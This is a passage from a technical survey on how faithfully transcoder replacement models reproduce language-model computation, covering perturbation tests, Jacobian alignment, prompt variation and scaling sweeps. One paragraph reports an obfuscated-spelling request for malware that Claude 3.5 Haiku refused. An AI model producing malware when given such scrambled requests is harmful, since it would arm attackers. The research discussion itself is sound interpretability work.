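The network from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), shows why the internal change is necessary. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

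If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can change one without touching the others.

The CLT uses only its lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four of them each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four each activate when one of the XORs is false, and cancel the corresponding outputs. The original network computes e–h from the inputs and then i from e–h, whereas the CLT computes e–h and i separately, both directly from the inputs.

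Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e and g are both 1. Now set e to 0 in the residual stream between the two layers:

| | i before the change | i after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 |
| PLTs | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 |

The CLT's output doesn't change, because its features had already written i before the perturbation and nothing in its second layer reads e. The PLTs respond correctly because their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and the altered values match those on an ordinary input where only c and d differ. No other measure would detect this difference, because both replacements reconstruct each layer perfectly on all sixteen inputs, which makes their error terms zero and would make their graph scores perfect.

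One reader of the study's online version suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1, without changing anything inside the network. With a = 0.5 in the example, the original network gives i = 0.5, but nothing in the training data forces the CLT to do the same. The researchers liked the idea and connected it with a result they couldn't yet explain, that CLTs do badly on memorised text, which ought to be easy.

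Another reader thought a faithful one-layer CLT could be built for this task, and asked whether the circuit would matter then. The reply was that a single-step model can match the outputs on every input but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps. The table supports this reply, at least if the goal is to predict what happens when the intermediate step fails.

### Direct effects and later effects

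In language models, researchers start from an attribution graph and test parts of it in the original. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a new activation for it and a range of layers. Within that range, adjust the recorded MLP outputs by the change in what the feature writes, and hold them there.
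3. Run the original model onwards from the end of the range. The remaining MLPs compute normally, but attention patterns stay as recorded.
4. Apply the transcoder's encoders to the altered residual stream to see how later features respond, and read off the new next-token probabilities.

Holding the MLP outputs fixed within the range prevents double counting. A CLT feature may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model layer 2's output may partly cause layer 3's. Adding the feature's vector at both layers during a normal run would then count its effect on layer 3 twice.

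Some perturbation results are nearly certain in advance. Suppose a "Dallas" feature adds 6 to the input of a Texas feature along a direct edge. That 6 is the Dallas feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the Texas feature reads. Setting the Dallas feature to zero removes this contribution from the residual stream, so the Texas feature's input falls by 6. This drop doesn't involve the original MLPs, and the same calculation would hold for two features with random directions.

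Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are therefore almost guaranteed to agree with the graph, and fully guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads. The effects that follow are more informative. If the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to a feature that promotes "Austin", the "Austin" feature should weaken too, but only if the original MLPs respond to the missing information about Texas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the features in such experiments belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect of manipulating them in the original model's output.

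Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=" is an example of a later effect. In the graph, one path works out the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. The features for "6 + 9" and for a sum ending in 5 weakened, the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The model may have used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same reasoning would suggest that suppressing the 9 gives 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so they warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

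Tests like this one are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several related features together, check only the direction of the effects, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero doesn't change the answer enough. On the acronym prompt that the model completes with "DAG", reversing the sign of the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect, and the effect was clear only at −5 times the feature's normal activation. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. The need for such strong interventions could also mean that the graph overstates the feature's importance.

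### Ablations on 20 prompts

Two broader tests were not limited to promising cases. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, by removing its contribution from the original model.

They first compared the resulting KL divergence with three quantities that might predict it: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its total influence on the output along all paths in the graph. Influence predicted the divergence best and activation worst. The advantage of influence over direct edge weight matters because it means that the longer paths carry information about the original model.

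In the second test, which looked at pairs of features, the researchers removed each feature's contribution at its own layer and the next two, then measured the relative change in every later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score averaged 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Few pairs had a large influence score and no effect, or the reverse. Such mismatches could easily have been common, because initially inactive components might have switched on and compensated for the loss.

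The correlation of 0.72 is weaker evidence for the graph than it appears, for two reasons. It uses only the rank order of the absolute changes, so it would be just as high if all the predicted effects were ten times too large or had the wrong sign. It also mixes informative feature pairs with pairs for which agreement is nearly guaranteed. If the ablated feature is at layer 5, the patch holds the MLP outputs of layers 5 to 7 fixed, so features that read at layers 6, 7 and 8 can receive only direct effects. The original MLPs' response can affect only features that read at layer 9 or later. A separate correlation for those later pairs would be a better test of the graph.

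### The same change in both models

The most demanding of Anthropic's tests compares whole internal states. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the 18-layer model and its local replacement model at a single token. They froze attention patterns in both models and held the recorded errors constant in the replacement. The two models agree exactly without a perturbation, so any difference after one comes from how they respond to it.

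They tried three kinds of perturbation:

- **An encoder direction.** They add a feature's reading direction to the residual stream. The replacement is most sensitive to these directions, but the original may not be.
- **A random direction.** This favours neither model, but much of the change may fall in dimensions that the network hardly uses.
- **An upstream feature.** They change the activation of an earlier feature and let the effect spread. They consider this the closest to what happens in normal text.

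At each later layer $\ell$, subtracting the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones gives a change $\Delta_\ell$ in the original and $\hat\Delta_\ell$ in the replacement. Cosine similarity and normalised squared error measure how closely the two changes match. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the cosine similarity one layer after the perturbation ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across perturbation types and starting layers.

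If a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.4 describe the same change, the replacement's change must be either the right length or 40% too short, so its size is not yet badly wrong after one layer. Over further layers, the direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become so wrong that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic.

They suspect the frozen normalisation. Before each step the original divides the residual stream by its current length, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the length from the unperturbed run. For a stream $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, leaving out constant factors, the next layer receives

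$$\text{original:}\quad \frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x+\delta \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{local replacement:}\quad \frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

If $\delta$ is as long as $x$ and at right angles to it, the perturbed stream is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as before. The replacement's next layer receives an input 41% larger than the original's. Its features respond too strongly, which lengthens the stream further, so the excess is even larger at the following layer. The replacement's input and the original's point in the same direction, which would explain why direction is preserved better than size.

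Freezing the normalization denominators makes the edges of an attribution graph add up exactly, so the error it introduces comes from the method and not from a defect in the transcoders. Recomputing the denominators during the test would show how much of the total error comes from freezing them. The remaining error would come from the features themselves, or from recorded error terms that should have changed but didn't.

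A cosine similarity of 0.8 should also be compared with the score of a replacement that doesn't respond to the perturbation. Some agreement between residual streams is automatic, because the stream carries the perturbation forward in both models even if no layer reacts to it. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and the original's layer responds by adding a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement that didn't respond at all would then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36.

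Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay over several layers seems at odds with the success of their case studies. This is probably partly because the case studies are a less strict test. In them, a group of features only has to push the answer in the expected direction, whereas here the replacement model has to get every component of the change right. They summarize their results by saying that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it.

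### Comparing Jacobians

If the perturbation is extremely small, researchers don't need to run it at all. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of each output component with respect to each input component. For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the output changes by about $J\delta$, so the Jacobian contains the response to every small perturbation at once. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed comparing the Jacobians of an MLP and its replacement on this basis. The comparison, Jacobian alignment, is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when their entries are written out as long vectors:

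$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} J^{\text{MLP}}_{ij}\,J^{\text{T}}_{ij}}{\lVert J^{\text{MLP}} \rVert_F\,\lVert J^{\text{T}} \rVert_F}$$

Here $J^{\text{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In Olah's absolute-value network, comparing Jacobians reveals a mismatch that comparing outputs misses. The repeated data point has the value 1 in its first three inputs and 0 elsewhere. The original layer's Jacobian for those three inputs is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's memorised feature produces the same output at that point, so the reconstruction error is zero. But the feature responds to the sum of the three inputs and writes to all three outputs, so all nine entries of its Jacobian are equal. Raising the first input slightly therefore raises one output in the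 original and three in the transcoder. The alignment between the two Jacobians is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the measure to Gemma 3 4B and the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. A transcoder's Jacobian is easy to take apart, since each active feature contributes its writing direction times its reading direction:

$$J^{\text{T}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^\top$$

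They could therefore compute the alignment for any subset of the features. At layer 22, the results were:

| Features included | Alignment with the MLP |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

Neuron features are again those that match a single MLP neuron, here with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both directions. The other features may still help reconstruct the output, but they add almost nothing in this test. The pattern held in the other layers and in six Gemma Scope transcoders for models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, except that the non-neuron features did somewhat better in the last few layers.

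An alignment of 0.3 is low, but a transcoder with 47 active features can't realistically reach 1, because its Jacobian has a rank of at most 47, while the MLP's is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, the best possible transcoder would reach only $\sqrt{47/2560} \approx 0.14$. Real MLPs respond much more strongly in some directions than others, so the maximum is higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated it for each layer and found that the most active neurons, at the same L0, achieved most of that maximum. In late layers, the transcoders' alignment was 0.1–0.2 lower than the neurons', so sparsity alone doesn't explain why it is low.

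The rank limit is also one reason Lindsey and colleagues give for preferring a replacement that uses a sparse set of linear maps. Each map can pass on many directions, whereas a feature writes in one fixed direction. On the 18-layer model, these replacements had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same L0.

Researchers could also use the measure as a training penalty. Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians, estimating it with random vectors to save compute, and this largely removed the memorised feature from the toy transcoder. But Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian has one strong direction for that concept and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing, and a perfect match would copy those too.

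Jacobian alignment covers only small changes at one layer. It misses larger changes, such as setting a feature to zero, and the jump when a JumpReLU feature crosses its threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski list as a limitation that they measured only first-order agreement, not faithfulness under interventions. One of their case studies used a larger change, and its result is consistent with their Jacobian results. In transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for features that write to the part of layer 18's output involved in addition. Removing the contributions of the neuron features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect.

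### Agreement and conflict with output measures

On the 18-layer model, CLTs beat PLTs on reconstruction error and next-token agreement, but they have no such clear lead in perturbation tests. Because squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by the same proportion. They found broadly similar cosine similarities for the two designs, and PLTs had the lower squared error one layer after the perturbation. For the largest dictionaries, the PLTs' error then grew slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because their paths are longer. Larger CLTs reproduced outputs better than smaller ones but did not respond to perturbations more faithfully.

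The metrics conflict more sharply for neurons. Without a trained correction, the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B do badly on both FVU and KL divergence, yet their Jacobian alignment matches or exceeds that of the transcoders in late layers. This is partly because cosine similarity ignores overall scale, while FVU heavily penalises errors in scale. The Jacobian comparison also leaves out Gemma 3's extra normalisation step, the suspected cause of the high FVU. The neurons have a built-in advantage because they are taken from the MLP and respond to a changed input exactly as they would there. Once a linear correction brings the neurons' KL divergence below the transcoders', KL divergence and Jacobian alignment both favour the neurons, while FVU does not. However, low KL divergence does not guarantee a faithful response, since transcoders trained on it can learn to compensate for one another's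 errors.

It is less certain whether the shortcut from the Boolean network also occurs in language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares a CLT and a set of PLTs on Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT graph, features for present-tense verbs in general combine with features for forms of "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to the general verb features in the CLT graph, where the features promoting "sell" connect mainly to the first two layers. One would conclude from the PLTs that the model uses general grammar with a memorised correction, but from the CLT that it uses pure lookup.

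To check that the verb features were real, the researchers set them to −0.7 times their normal activation, and the model predicted "selling" instead. The same intervention also produced participles in a licence they had made up. In a separate check, the features activated on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. But the steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of a model whose last layer is 25, so much of their effect on the output is direct, and interventions nearly always confirm direct effects. A stronger test would change an earlier feature and measure whether the verb features respond through the original MLPs. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the extra step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

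Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from two open CLTs, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its squared writing strength that goes to later layers instead of its own. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its reading direction resembled that of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. The same pattern could also appear in a faithful CLT, because a feature that represents the combined work of several layers need not resemble a single neuron in one of them. Perturbing those features in both the original and replacement models, and comparing the effects layer by layer, would help distinguish these explanations.

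## Variation between prompts and outside the training distribution

Researchers usually report fidelity as an average over a test set, but they draw an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. A transcoder with high average fidelity can still do badly on a particular prompt, because its accuracy varies with the tokens, topic, language, length and format of the text.

### Averages and single prompts

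Suppose two transcoders both have an average FVU of 20% over many prompts. The first has an FVU of 20% on every prompt. The second has 10% on nine prompts out of ten and 110% on the tenth, where it does worse than a constant output. The average would mislead anyone using the second transcoder to study the tenth prompt.

To prevent this, a report could add the median and the worst 5% of per-prompt scores, separate results for each kind of text, and the score on the prompt under study. Top-1 agreement on a single prompt is either yes or no, so KL divergence and the reconstruction error at each token are more useful. On the Dallas prompt, a large error at "Dallas" matters more than a small one at "the".

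Rare failures only show up in a large test set. If a replacement model matches the original on all of $n$ random prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 prompts. A researcher needs about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one prompt in a hundred.

Even when the model gives the same answer to several prompts, the features involved can differ. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming couplets and found features for the rhyme word before the model began the line, but only in about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the CLT has no features for some of the planned words. An average fidelity score can't distinguish between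 these explanations, though unusually large errors on the other poems would suggest that the CLT is missing features.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

Many tokens are so predictable that different models agree on them. Hu and colleagues found that their reasoning model and the base model ranked the same token first 60.8% of the time, across 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written. Ameisen and colleagues report a lower figure, 50%, for their full replacement model, but they left out every token that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

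For example, suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 95% of confident predictions and 50% of the others:

| Share of confident predictions in the test | Overall agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 86% |

Ameisen and colleagues also kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly. Such a filter can hide a failure to reproduce the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports an example, although it studies pruned circuits instead of transcoders. A pruned circuit keeps some of a network's own components and replaces the output of the rest with fixed or substitute values. One circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something agreed with the full model on 98.7% of the prompts that the model got right, but reproduced only 9.3% of the model's errors.

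Giving errors half of the weight in the search for the circuit raised agreement on errors to 37.0%. Searching with 500 correct and 500 incorrect examples raised it to 44.2%, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.4%. In a further test, restoring omitted attention heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, which means that much of what produced the errors lay outside the circuit. A full replacement model keeps all of the attention heads, so it may not have the same weakness, but we can't find out by testing it only on correct predictions.

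### The agent-memory test on Qwen3

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report agreement nearly twice as high as Anthropic's 50%. They study AI agents that store facts between conversations. The agent extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact or do nothing (Manage), and answers a question from the stored facts (Read). They trace each of these three stages with PLTs for four Qwen3 models, using 163,840 features per layer.

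The transcoders for the smallest and largest models are sparser than those for the middle two, so differences between the models' circuits could come from the transcoders. To check this, Mao and colleagues ran 50 prompts per stage on each model and compared the replacement's next-token prediction with the original's. They computed KL divergence over the top 100 logits. The table gives averages over the three stages.

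| Model | Transcoder variant | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Sparser | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3 4B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3 14B | Sparser | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% is 148 matches and 97.3% is 146. A difference of two prompts is too small to show that either variant is better.

Mao and colleagues don't state whether they added the errors back or froze attention in this test. Their local replacement model for tracing does both, and they seem to have used it here too. The KL divergences are about a hundred times lower than the 0.20 of the best uncorrected GPT-2 replacement, although these networks have 28 to 40 layers compared with GPT-2's 12.

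An error-corrected model should match the original exactly, but rounding can explain small differences. The study used bfloat16, a number format with low precision. Between 16 and 32, where a model's largest logits often lie, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If two tokens are equally likely and rounding shifts one of their logits by a single step, the KL divergence is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.002$$

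which is about the size of the reported values. Rounding can also swap two nearly tied tokens, which could account for the few mismatches.

At 0.6B, removing the ten main Manage features changed the probability of the model's prediction by 0.259 more than removing random features did. For Write and Read, the differences were only 0.004 and 0.012. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason for these small effects. That argument would be weaker if the errors were added back, because the agreement would then not measure the transcoders' quality. The computation for Write and Read could be in the error terms instead of the features.

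Other evidence supports their conclusion. The Manage circuit was detectable at 0.6B with the same transcoders. A repeat on Gemma 3 with different transcoders gave the same order, with Manage detectable at 1B and the other two stages only at 4B. Measuring the FVU or replacement score on the Write and Read prompts would address the remaining doubt more directly.

Mao and colleagues' result would not be comparable with Anthropic's even if they didn't add the errors back. Their prompts end with the opening of a structured answer, which restricts what can follow. In the Manage stage, the model has to choose one of four operations. Mao and colleagues don't mention filtering out confident predictions. Anthropic used short excerpts from general text, such as a patent sentence about an optical fibre, and excluded the predictions that are easiest to match. The two studies also use different models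 and kinds of transcoder.

Mao and colleagues traced circuits only on prompts that the model handled correctly, then used the features to diagnose failures. On 193 questions that the 8B model answered badly, their method identified the responsible stage 76.2% of the time. This accuracy shows that the features are informative about failures, but it doesn't measure how well the transcoders reproduce the computation that went wrong.

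### An obfuscated request

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refuses. The graph contains refusal-related features at the start of the model's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph can't show which parts of the request led to the refusal.

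They explain that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so the CLT probably predicts the MLP outputs badly. The CLT was trained on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the scrambled spelling is a more likely cause than the chat format.

An average over the conversation could easily hide this. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens with equal variance, and the FVU is 20% on 90 of them and 90% on the ten scrambled ones. The overall FVU is 27%, which is an ordinary value for a CLT. But a researcher tracing the refusal needs those ten tokens.

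Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough judgement that they say is difficult to quantify. The estimate is not a fidelity score, because a graph can also fail to give insight when the important step happens in attention or when the graph is too complex to follow. They chose their published case studies from the successes, and warn that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

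### From base models to chat models

Developers train many open dictionaries on a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and other researchers then apply them to its chat version. The chat version has different weights and processes different text. The available measurements are of SAEs, not transcoders.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the chat version, using 549 items that the model refused or got wrong. After the last layer, the SAE explained an average of 50% of the variance per item, with a cosine similarity of 0.72. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a similar result for base-model SAEs on a Llama chat model, where they explained at most 49% of the variance. That model was quantised (its weights were stored at reduced precision), and the test used only the final token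 position. Either could have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of moving to a chat model, researchers would also need each SAE's score on its own base model with the same text.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) is more optimistic. It applies SAEs trained on base models to Llama and Qwen chat models, and notes that the developers of both SAE collections report strong reconstruction on chat models. It also reports that changing individual features altered the chat models' output as expected.

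Successful steering is weak evidence of good reconstruction. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, intervening on the SAE's features flipped the result in all 30 test cases, although the SAE explained only half of the variance. A few features can be useful for steering even if the SAE fails to reconstruct much of the activation.

Scores also depend on the layer. An earlier check in the same study gave 82% of variance explained and a cosine similarity of 0.90, but it used activations taken four layers before the one the SAE was meant for. A good score at one layer therefore doesn't establish that a dictionary transfers well in general.

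Transcoders have a further problem because they imitate the base model's MLPs. If fine-tuning changed an MLP, even a perfect copy of the old one would be wrong. Hu and colleagues measured 71.5% top-1 agreement when they used the older MLPs in their reasoning model, and perfect transcoders for those MLPs would give exactly the same result. Lighter fine-tuning would probably reduce agreement less.

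Researchers could separate the two changes with transcoders that already exist. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page describes transcoders for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of five Gemma 3 models. The test would run the pretrained model's transcoders on four combinations:

| | Web text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Ordinary test | Effect of the text |
| Instruction-tuned model | Effect of the weights | Both effects |

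*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a related design to autoencoders that describe an activation in words and then reconstruct it from the description. The fine-tuned models range from one given a single pass of light preference training to one trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. The study compares reconstruction on neutral prompts and on each model's specialist subject, and relates the losses to how far fine-tuning moved the activations. The same comparison would work for transcoders.

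### Languages, reasoning and long contexts

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained CLTs on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They did this even for language models whose training data was 90% English, because the features might otherwise favour the dominant language. This was a precaution, so it isn't evidence of how much accuracy an English-heavy CLT would lose.

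Their other results suggest that an English-heavy CLT should transfer better in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. They measured how evenly each feature's activations were spread across the five languages. In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were mostly shared between languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. Arabic may be especially difficult at the start of the network, because the tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble. A CLT trained mainly on English would be less likely to learn features for that.

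Even transcoders trained on the right model can be mismatched to reasoning text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of web text and uses them to check written reasoning. A low error on web pages would not guarantee a low error on a chain of calculations. The researchers also dropped the special beginning-of-text token because it destabilised training, although prompts normally start with it.

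Evidence is most limited for long contexts. The Write prompts that Mao and colleagues traced on the 8B model averaged 53 tokens, and they caution that longer conversations may involve other mechanisms. Fidelity doesn't necessarily fall with length. If an attention head averages equally over $n$ positions whose errors are unrelated and equally large, the combined error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the size of each one, but if the errors all point the same way, averaging doesn't reduce them. Measuring FVU and KL divergence separately for early and late positions in long texts would show which case is closer to reality.

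Graph scores on long prompts should be interpreted carefully. To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes explore only the most influential nodes and count the rest as errors. This could lower the score even if the transcoder is as accurate as on short prompts.

### Why fidelity falls on unfamiliar text

One possible cause is that the dictionary lacks features for concepts that were rare in its training text. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this as a reason for error nodes in general, and it fits the scrambled request. It is also consistent with the Llama result, where SAEs four times as wide did no better on the chat model, because more features don't help if the training text never contained the relevant concepts. But quantisation could also produce an error that a larger dictionary doesn't fix.

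The activations might also have an unusual size. This is clearly a problem for outlier tokens, but it doesn't seem to explain the Qwen3-1.7B result. At a cosine similarity of 0.72, even the best rescaling would explain only about $0.72^2 = 52\%$ of the squared length, barely more than the reported 50%. This comparison is approximate because it uses averages and ignores centring, but most of the error must be in the direction.

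The encoder's thresholds are a third possible cause. A threshold that suits web text may keep a useful feature inactive in a chat, or let too many other features activate. Fixed thresholds raised the FVU of the BatchTopK CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base by about 2 points even on familiar kinds of text. But thresholds are unlikely to be the main cause in the chat-model tests. According to *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, the Llama SAEs use JumpReLU, while the Qwen SAE in that study uses TopK, which has no thresholds. If the SAE for Qwen3-1.7B also uses TopK, then SAEs with and without thresholds both lost about half of the variance.

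Researchers could help separate these causes by separately testing three changes to the same transcoder on the unfamiliar text. They could replace the fixed thresholds with a TopK rule at the usual L0, rescale each token's input to a typical size, or train a small additional dictionary on the remaining error. If only the additional dictionary lowers the error on new examples of that text, the original transcoder probably lacked the necessary features.

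## Effects of dictionary size, sparsity and model scale

A larger dictionary can supply features that a smaller one lacks, so enlarging the dictionary is the obvious way to try to improve a replacement model. The benefit of the extra features is harder to measure, because L0, the amount of training and the compute required usually change along with dictionary size.

### Designing a sweep

Researchers comparing transcoders with different dictionary sizes have to hold L0 constant, because a transcoder with more active features reconstructs better even if its dictionary is no larger. TopK makes this easy, but with JumpReLU the same sparsity penalty can give a different L0 at each size. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that L0 grew with the size of the CLT unless they also strengthened the penalty.

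Researchers can also train each dictionary size at several sparsity levels and compare whole trade-off curves. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* does this for three sizes between 32,768 and 131,072 features, each with 32, 64 and 128 active features. Which size is better depends on the choice of L0 only if the curves cross.

A single pair of runs can still be informative. If the larger dictionary has both lower error and lower L0, sparsity can't explain the improvement, and the gain would be even larger at equal L0. If it has lower error but higher L0, the pair doesn't show whether size helped.

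Training length also complicates comparisons between dictionary sizes. If every dictionary is trained on the same number of tokens, each feature in a larger dictionary activates less often and may be learned less well. But if larger dictionaries are trained on more tokens, the comparison measures the combined effect of dictionary size and training length.

### Anthropic's sweeps

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of increasing size on two models. All feature counts and L0 values in this table are totals over layers.

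| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Range of dictionary sizes | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Sparsity penalty | same at every size | stronger at larger sizes |
| L0 as size increased | roughly constant | fell |
| Training text | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Training tokens, largest CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0, largest CLT | 88 | 235 |
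| Normalised error, largest CLT | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Reconstruction error fell as dictionary size increased on both models. Zhuo and colleagues object that L0 also changed with dictionary size in these sweeps, so the two effects can't be separated. The objection is fair for the Haiku sweep, although fewer features were active in its larger dictionaries, which should have made reconstruction harder. It applies much less to the 18-layer model, where L0 hardly changed.

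Training length is the bigger problem. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model had 33 times as many features as the smallest, so it trained for nearly 33 times as long. Since training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the largest CLT must have taken close to 1,000 times as much compute to train.

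Features in the 10-million-feature CLT activated an average of only about 26,000 times each during training, which used 3 billion tokens with 88 active features per token. In the main CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the average was about a million. The large CLTs might have improved further with more data, so the sweep may underestimate the benefit of a larger dictionary.

Top-1 agreement between the full replacement model and the original rose with the size of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), reaching 50% for the largest. The replacement and completeness scores also rose, but with diminishing returns. Larger CLTs also had more interpretable features, as judged by a language model.

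In perturbation tests, by contrast, larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The direction of the replacement model's response was about equally accurate at all dictionary sizes, except for a mild decline in the largest dictionaries when the perturbation came from an earlier feature. The magnitude of the response was also less accurate with larger dictionaries.

Ameisen and colleagues don't identify the cause, but larger dictionaries have narrower features, which a small change in the input might switch on or off more easily. They tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". One feature of the 300,000-feature CLT was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the "during" features in the 30-million-feature CLT were active on only one. Narrow features also make it harder to compare graphs for different prompts, because the same concept appears as different nodes.

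### Scaling laws for size and sparsity

The cleanest measurements come from Zhuo and colleagues, because Cross-Layer TopK fixes L0 exactly. They trained a separate CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base for each setting, always on 3.2 billion tokens and with the same learning rate. In one series they varied the number of features per layer, $m$, from 8,192 to 32,768 with an average of 10 active per layer. In the other they varied the average number of active features per layer, $k$, from 5 to 20 with $m$ fixed at 32,768. The FVU, averaged over layers, followed a power law in each:

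$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

In relative terms, doubling the dictionary lowers the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. The main CLT has an FVU of 27.1%, so twice as many active features would lower it to about 24.7%, and half as many would raise it to 29.6%.

A shift in L0 can badly distort a sweep over dictionary size. With these exponents, if the dictionary doubled while L0 fell by 57%, the FVU would stay the same, and a researcher who ignored L0 would conclude that the extra features had no effect.

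Enlarging the dictionary has steeply diminishing returns. Halving the FVU through dictionary size alone would take about 76 times as many features, or 2.5 million per layer. Halving it by increasing $k$ alone would take over 200 times as many active features, which would defeat the purpose of a sparse replacement.

Both of those projections go far beyond the data, since each series covers only a factor of four. Zhuo and colleagues also fit a pure power law, which falls towards zero for ever. Real reconstruction error might instead level off at a floor $c$, because some of an MLP's output may have no sparse description:

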